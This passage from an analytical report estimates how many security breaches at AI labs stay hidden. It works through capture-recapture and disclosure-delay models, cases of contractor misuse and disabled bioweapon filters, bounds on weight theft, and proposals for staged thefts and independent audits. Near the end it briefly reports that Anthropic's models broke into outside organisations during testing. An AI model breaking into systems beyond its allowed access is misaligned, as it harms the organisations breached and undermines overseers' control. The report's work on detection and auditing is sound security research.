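- Every breach has the same chance of being on a given list.
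- Being on one list does not change a breach's chance of being on the other.

Matching entries is difficult even with so few cases. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos, outside their assigned work. An outside tip had alerted the company in April. This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported that month, since both accounts involve contractors and a few weeks' access to Mythos. But The Next Web does not connect the two, so someone compiling a list could reasonably count one breach or two. It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI had one serious incident in 2023 or two.

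The two lists are not independent either, and the result depends on what counts as a press case. Suppose journalists were the first to reveal five breaches and prosecutors were the first to reveal four. If each list includes only those breaches, the lists don't overlap, and the formula gives a total of 29. If the press list instead includes every breach that newspapers covered, it has all nine, because newspapers also cover prosecutions. The overlap is then four, and the formula gives (10 × 5) / 5 − 1 = 9, which would mean that none are hidden.

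Even with better definitions, the estimate would have other problems. Staff who are angry that their employer has kept a breach quiet may talk to a reporter, but they have less reason to if the company has called the FBI. That would reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too high. Breaches by skilled foreign spies are unlikely to appear on either list, which would make the estimate too low. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

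### Breaches that have not surfaced yet

Some breaches are hidden only for now. Suppose that breaches which eventually become public take 18 months on average to do so. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a breach still secret has the same chance of coming out each month, however old it is. About 49% of the breaches that happened exactly a year ago and will ever surface would now be public. Breaches from the whole of the past year have had only six months on average, so the share is lower. If they happened at a steady rate over T months and the average delay is τ months, the share already public is:

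1 − (τ / T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

With T at 12 and τ at 18, this comes to about 27%.

| Average delay | Share of the past year's surfacing breaches already public | Multiply the public count by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 27% | 3.7 |
| 36 months | 15% | 6.7 |

If breaches take an average of 18 months to become public, three public breaches from the past year would imply that about 11 from that year will eventually surface. This estimate excludes breaches that never surface.

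Eighteen months is roughly the average of the two real delays, but they are counted from different points. OpenAI's delay of about 15 months starts when executives told staff, and Google's delay of nearly 22 months starts with the first upload. If both were counted from detection, the average would be about nine months, because the public learned of the Google theft only 68 days after the company did. Counting both from the breach itself would give 18 to 20 months, and this is the right measure for estimating how many of a given year's breaches are still secret.

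Observed delays are also shorter than true ones, because a breach that will take five years to surface cannot yet be in a list of recent cases. If the true average is 18 months, the breaches from the past year that are already public will have taken only about 3.6 months on average. The 2026 cases at OpenAI and Anthropic all came out within about two months, as one would expect even if most breaches take much longer.

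The exponential assumption is probably wrong in detail. A secret may become less likely to come out as people forget it and companies delete old logs, or a prosecution may expose it after years. With only two measured delays, nobody can check which pattern is more accurate.

### The argument that most breaches stay hidden

One argument that most breaches stay hidden is that both central cases came out partly by luck. Two people talked to a reporter in one, and Ding pitched a start-up in public in the other. More careful thieves do not appear in the public record, and they may well outnumber the careless ones.

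The labs also appear vulnerable to the attackers best at staying unnoticed. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

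Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal notes that Anthropic's own August risk report treated sophisticated insiders, and government hackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added in the report that no other leading developer could stop them either. So the ratings are probably about right, at least for Anthropic. A lab that cannot stop such attackers will often fail to notice them too.

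The same risk report also disclosed a gap in safeguards that went unnoticed for months. According to The Next Web, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later reviewed the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely.

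This was a failure of safeguards, not a theft, but an unauthorised user could have exploited it for eleven months without setting off an alert. Anthropic thinks somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors during that time.

All this shows that attackers could steal secrets without the labs noticing, but not how often they do. Intelligence services have limited staff and many targets, and Chinese companies have cheaper ways to catch up, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company that can copy some of a model's abilities this way has less need to steal the weights. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale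 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### The argument that serious breaches come out

The opposing view is that serious breaches rarely stay secret, even if small ones may, because too many people find out. Employees have to repair the damage, and victims have to protect themselves. A thief who wants to profit from stolen secrets needs colleagues, investors or customers, any of whom may talk. Ding's theft came to light in roughly this way. If a stolen method ends up in a competitor's product, the competitor's staff may wonder where it came from.

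Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 0.2% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that it comes out within a year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 20 people know, the chance is about 4% within a year and 11% within three years. The 0.2% figure is invented, but the comparison suggests that the number of people who know matters more than how serious the breach is. OpenAI told its whole staff about the 2023 intrusion. A lab that told only a small security team could probably keep a much worse breach secret for years.

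Breaches with many outside victims become public quickly. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that hackers had got into some of its systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports a second breach later that month through a cloud provider. Fireworks notified customers and published its findings as the investigation went on.

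One of those customers, the software company Notion, then published its own account, *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). It says Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that the hackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be only test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and by 8 November Notion knew that the hackers had accessed transcripts of its users' conversations with its AI. The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Fireworks had so many customers to warn that it could hardly have kept the breach quiet.

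Governments also reveal some of what they find, as the warning about distillation shows. But distillation is unusually easy for a lab to detect because the queries pass through its own service and leave a record there, while someone running stolen weights on their own computers leaves no such record.

The argument is therefore convincing for breaches that harm customers and for those that a lab has detected and many people know about. It is weak for quiet thefts of algorithmic secrets, which can be just as serious, because a foreign government could use a stolen training method for years without needing investors or customers.

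### The argument that nobody can know from this record

A third position is that the public record cannot settle the disagreement. Any number of public cases is compatible with almost any total number of breaches if the chance of a breach becoming public is low enough. More public cases would not solve this, because ten more next year could mean that labs had more breaches, that they had become better at detecting them, or that reporters had become more interested.

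The public record limits how many conspicuous breaches there are likely to have been. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, two public cases make it unlikely that there were more than about ten. Anyone who claims that labs are hiding dozens of breaches known to their entire staff therefore has to explain why so few employees have talked. The record sets no similar limit on stealthy breaches, as the example with 100 of them showed.

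This third argument is right about the total, but it doesn't imply that every total is equally plausible or that a lab should plan as if the number were zero. Both central cases came close to staying secret, so it would be surprising if there were no others. The public cases don't support an estimate much more precise than "more than two".

### No confirmed theft of model weights

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, the asset that labs guard most closely, as of December 2025. It also noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model. Both findings can be right, because someone who receives a copy legitimately can leak it without having stolen it.

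With K at zero, the simple formula gives a total of zero whatever the values of d and s. It is more useful to ask how many thefts could have happened without any of them becoming public. If each has a chance p of becoming public, the chance that all N stay secret is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

| Chance that a weight theft becomes public | Largest total compatible with no public cases |
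|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 2% | 148 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number may well be zero. Even without the table, 148 thefts would be very hard to believe, because there are only a few leading labs. The table shows only that an absence of public cases is strong evidence against such thefts if they are hard to hide, and weak evidence otherwise.

Weight theft should be easier to detect than most other kinds of theft because the files are so large, which suggests that few cases go unnoticed. But a lab that detected one would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet, and California's law would usually not require a report.

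Whether a theft becomes public also depends on who the thief is. If someone published the weights of a leading closed model, people would notice within hours, so the absence of public cases is excellent evidence that nobody has done this. Criminals selling copies would also run a high risk of exposure. A government that kept the weights to itself would not run that risk, so the absence of public cases is poor evidence that no government has them.

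#### What has happened since December 2025

The breach at Fireworks was the closest thing to a weight theft in the following year. The company said the early October incident affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights, and adds that Fireworks had at first found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. That finding changed within about five weeks, so an early statement that nobody took any weights may turn out to be wrong.

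The Fireworks case does not overturn the finding by Bengio and colleagues about leading labs. Fireworks hosts models for other companies and is not an AI lab in the sense used here. Hackers accessed the models, which were incomplete, but the accounts do not establish that anyone copied a usable set of weights. The case does show that weights, too, can be exposed at a supplier.

The hackers in the early October breach were criminals looking for money. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which hackers hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that victims have had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Charges that large are hard to overlook, but copying a model's weights would not produce any.

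As of early December 2026, there is still no publicly confirmed theft of a leading lab's finished model, including in the year's best-known incidents at the labs. The contractors who used Mythos took no weights, according to The Next Web. Hacktron's researchers reached source code, and distillation copies a model's behaviour, not its weights.

### What would narrow the range

The share of breaches that labs detect is unknown, as is the share of detected breaches that become public. Estimating each would require different data.

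Confidential reports to regulators could help estimate the share of serious breaches that become public. If an agency held 30 reports of serious breaches at labs and the public knew about three of them, that share would be about 10% for the kinds of breach that labs must report. The agency could publish the percentage without naming a lab or describing a breach. Current laws in California and New York are too narrow for this, so regulators would also need to ask about thefts of algorithmic secrets.

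Any count should come with a description of where the lab looked. After Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations, the office of U.S. Representative Casar asked which period, models and kinds of test the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered. It also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. These were the right questions, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

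#### Testing detection directly

The best way to measure d is to stage thefts. A lab could hire testers to copy harmless marked files out of its systems without warning the security team, and count how many attempts the team noticed. If the team noticed 20 out of 50, the estimated detection rate for thefts of that kind would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. Real spies may be better than the testers, so the true rate for the most dangerous attackers would probably be lower, but even a rough measurement would be much better than a guess.

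Log audits would provide a second measurement. Suppose a lab's own register lists 40 incidents from the past two years, and an outside team that has not seen the register finds 20 in the logs, 15 of which are also on the register. The Chapman formula gives a total of about 53. The two lists contain 45 different incidents, so about eight would be missing from both. These hypothetical lists are long enough for the method to work reasonably well, and two teams searching separately are much closer to independent than the press and the courts are. Both teams would still miss an intruder who deleted the logs.

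The audit has to cover systems that nobody considers risky. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not cover the contractor platforms, according to The Next Web. The company could investigate the gap later only because it had kept the raw transcripts.

#### Independent security audits

Outsiders will not fully trust figures that labs produce about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check labs' claims about safety and security, including how well the labs protect models and user data from theft. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its products, its internal systems and how it makes decisions. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

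The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They recommend the second level, at which auditors have more access and rely less on what the company tells them, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company was deceiving them about something important.

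An auditor today could find incidents that a lab had overlooked or never compiled into a single list, but could not prove that a determined lab was hiding nothing. Most undisclosed breaches probably do not involve such deception. Google's staff had overlooked Ding's uploads. OpenAI's executives had told the whole company about the intrusion, so an auditor who interviewed a few employees would very likely have heard of it.

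Auditors may also depend on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and would create a separate body to oversee them. They also want audit findings to expire when the conditions they were based on change. An audit that found no breach in January would not show whether a theft occurred in March.

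Labs could allow outside audits without waiting for a law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic thinks RAND's rating is unfair because RAND did not see its internal systems, it could let an auditor see them.

An auditor or regulator with complete registers from every lab could estimate the total without the public cases or s, by dividing the number of detected breaches by d. If the registers contained 60 breaches and staged thefts put d between 26% and 55%, the total would be between about 110 and 230. That range is still wide, but its upper end is only about twice its lower end, whereas the totals of 4 and 100 that fit the two public cases differ by a factor of 25.
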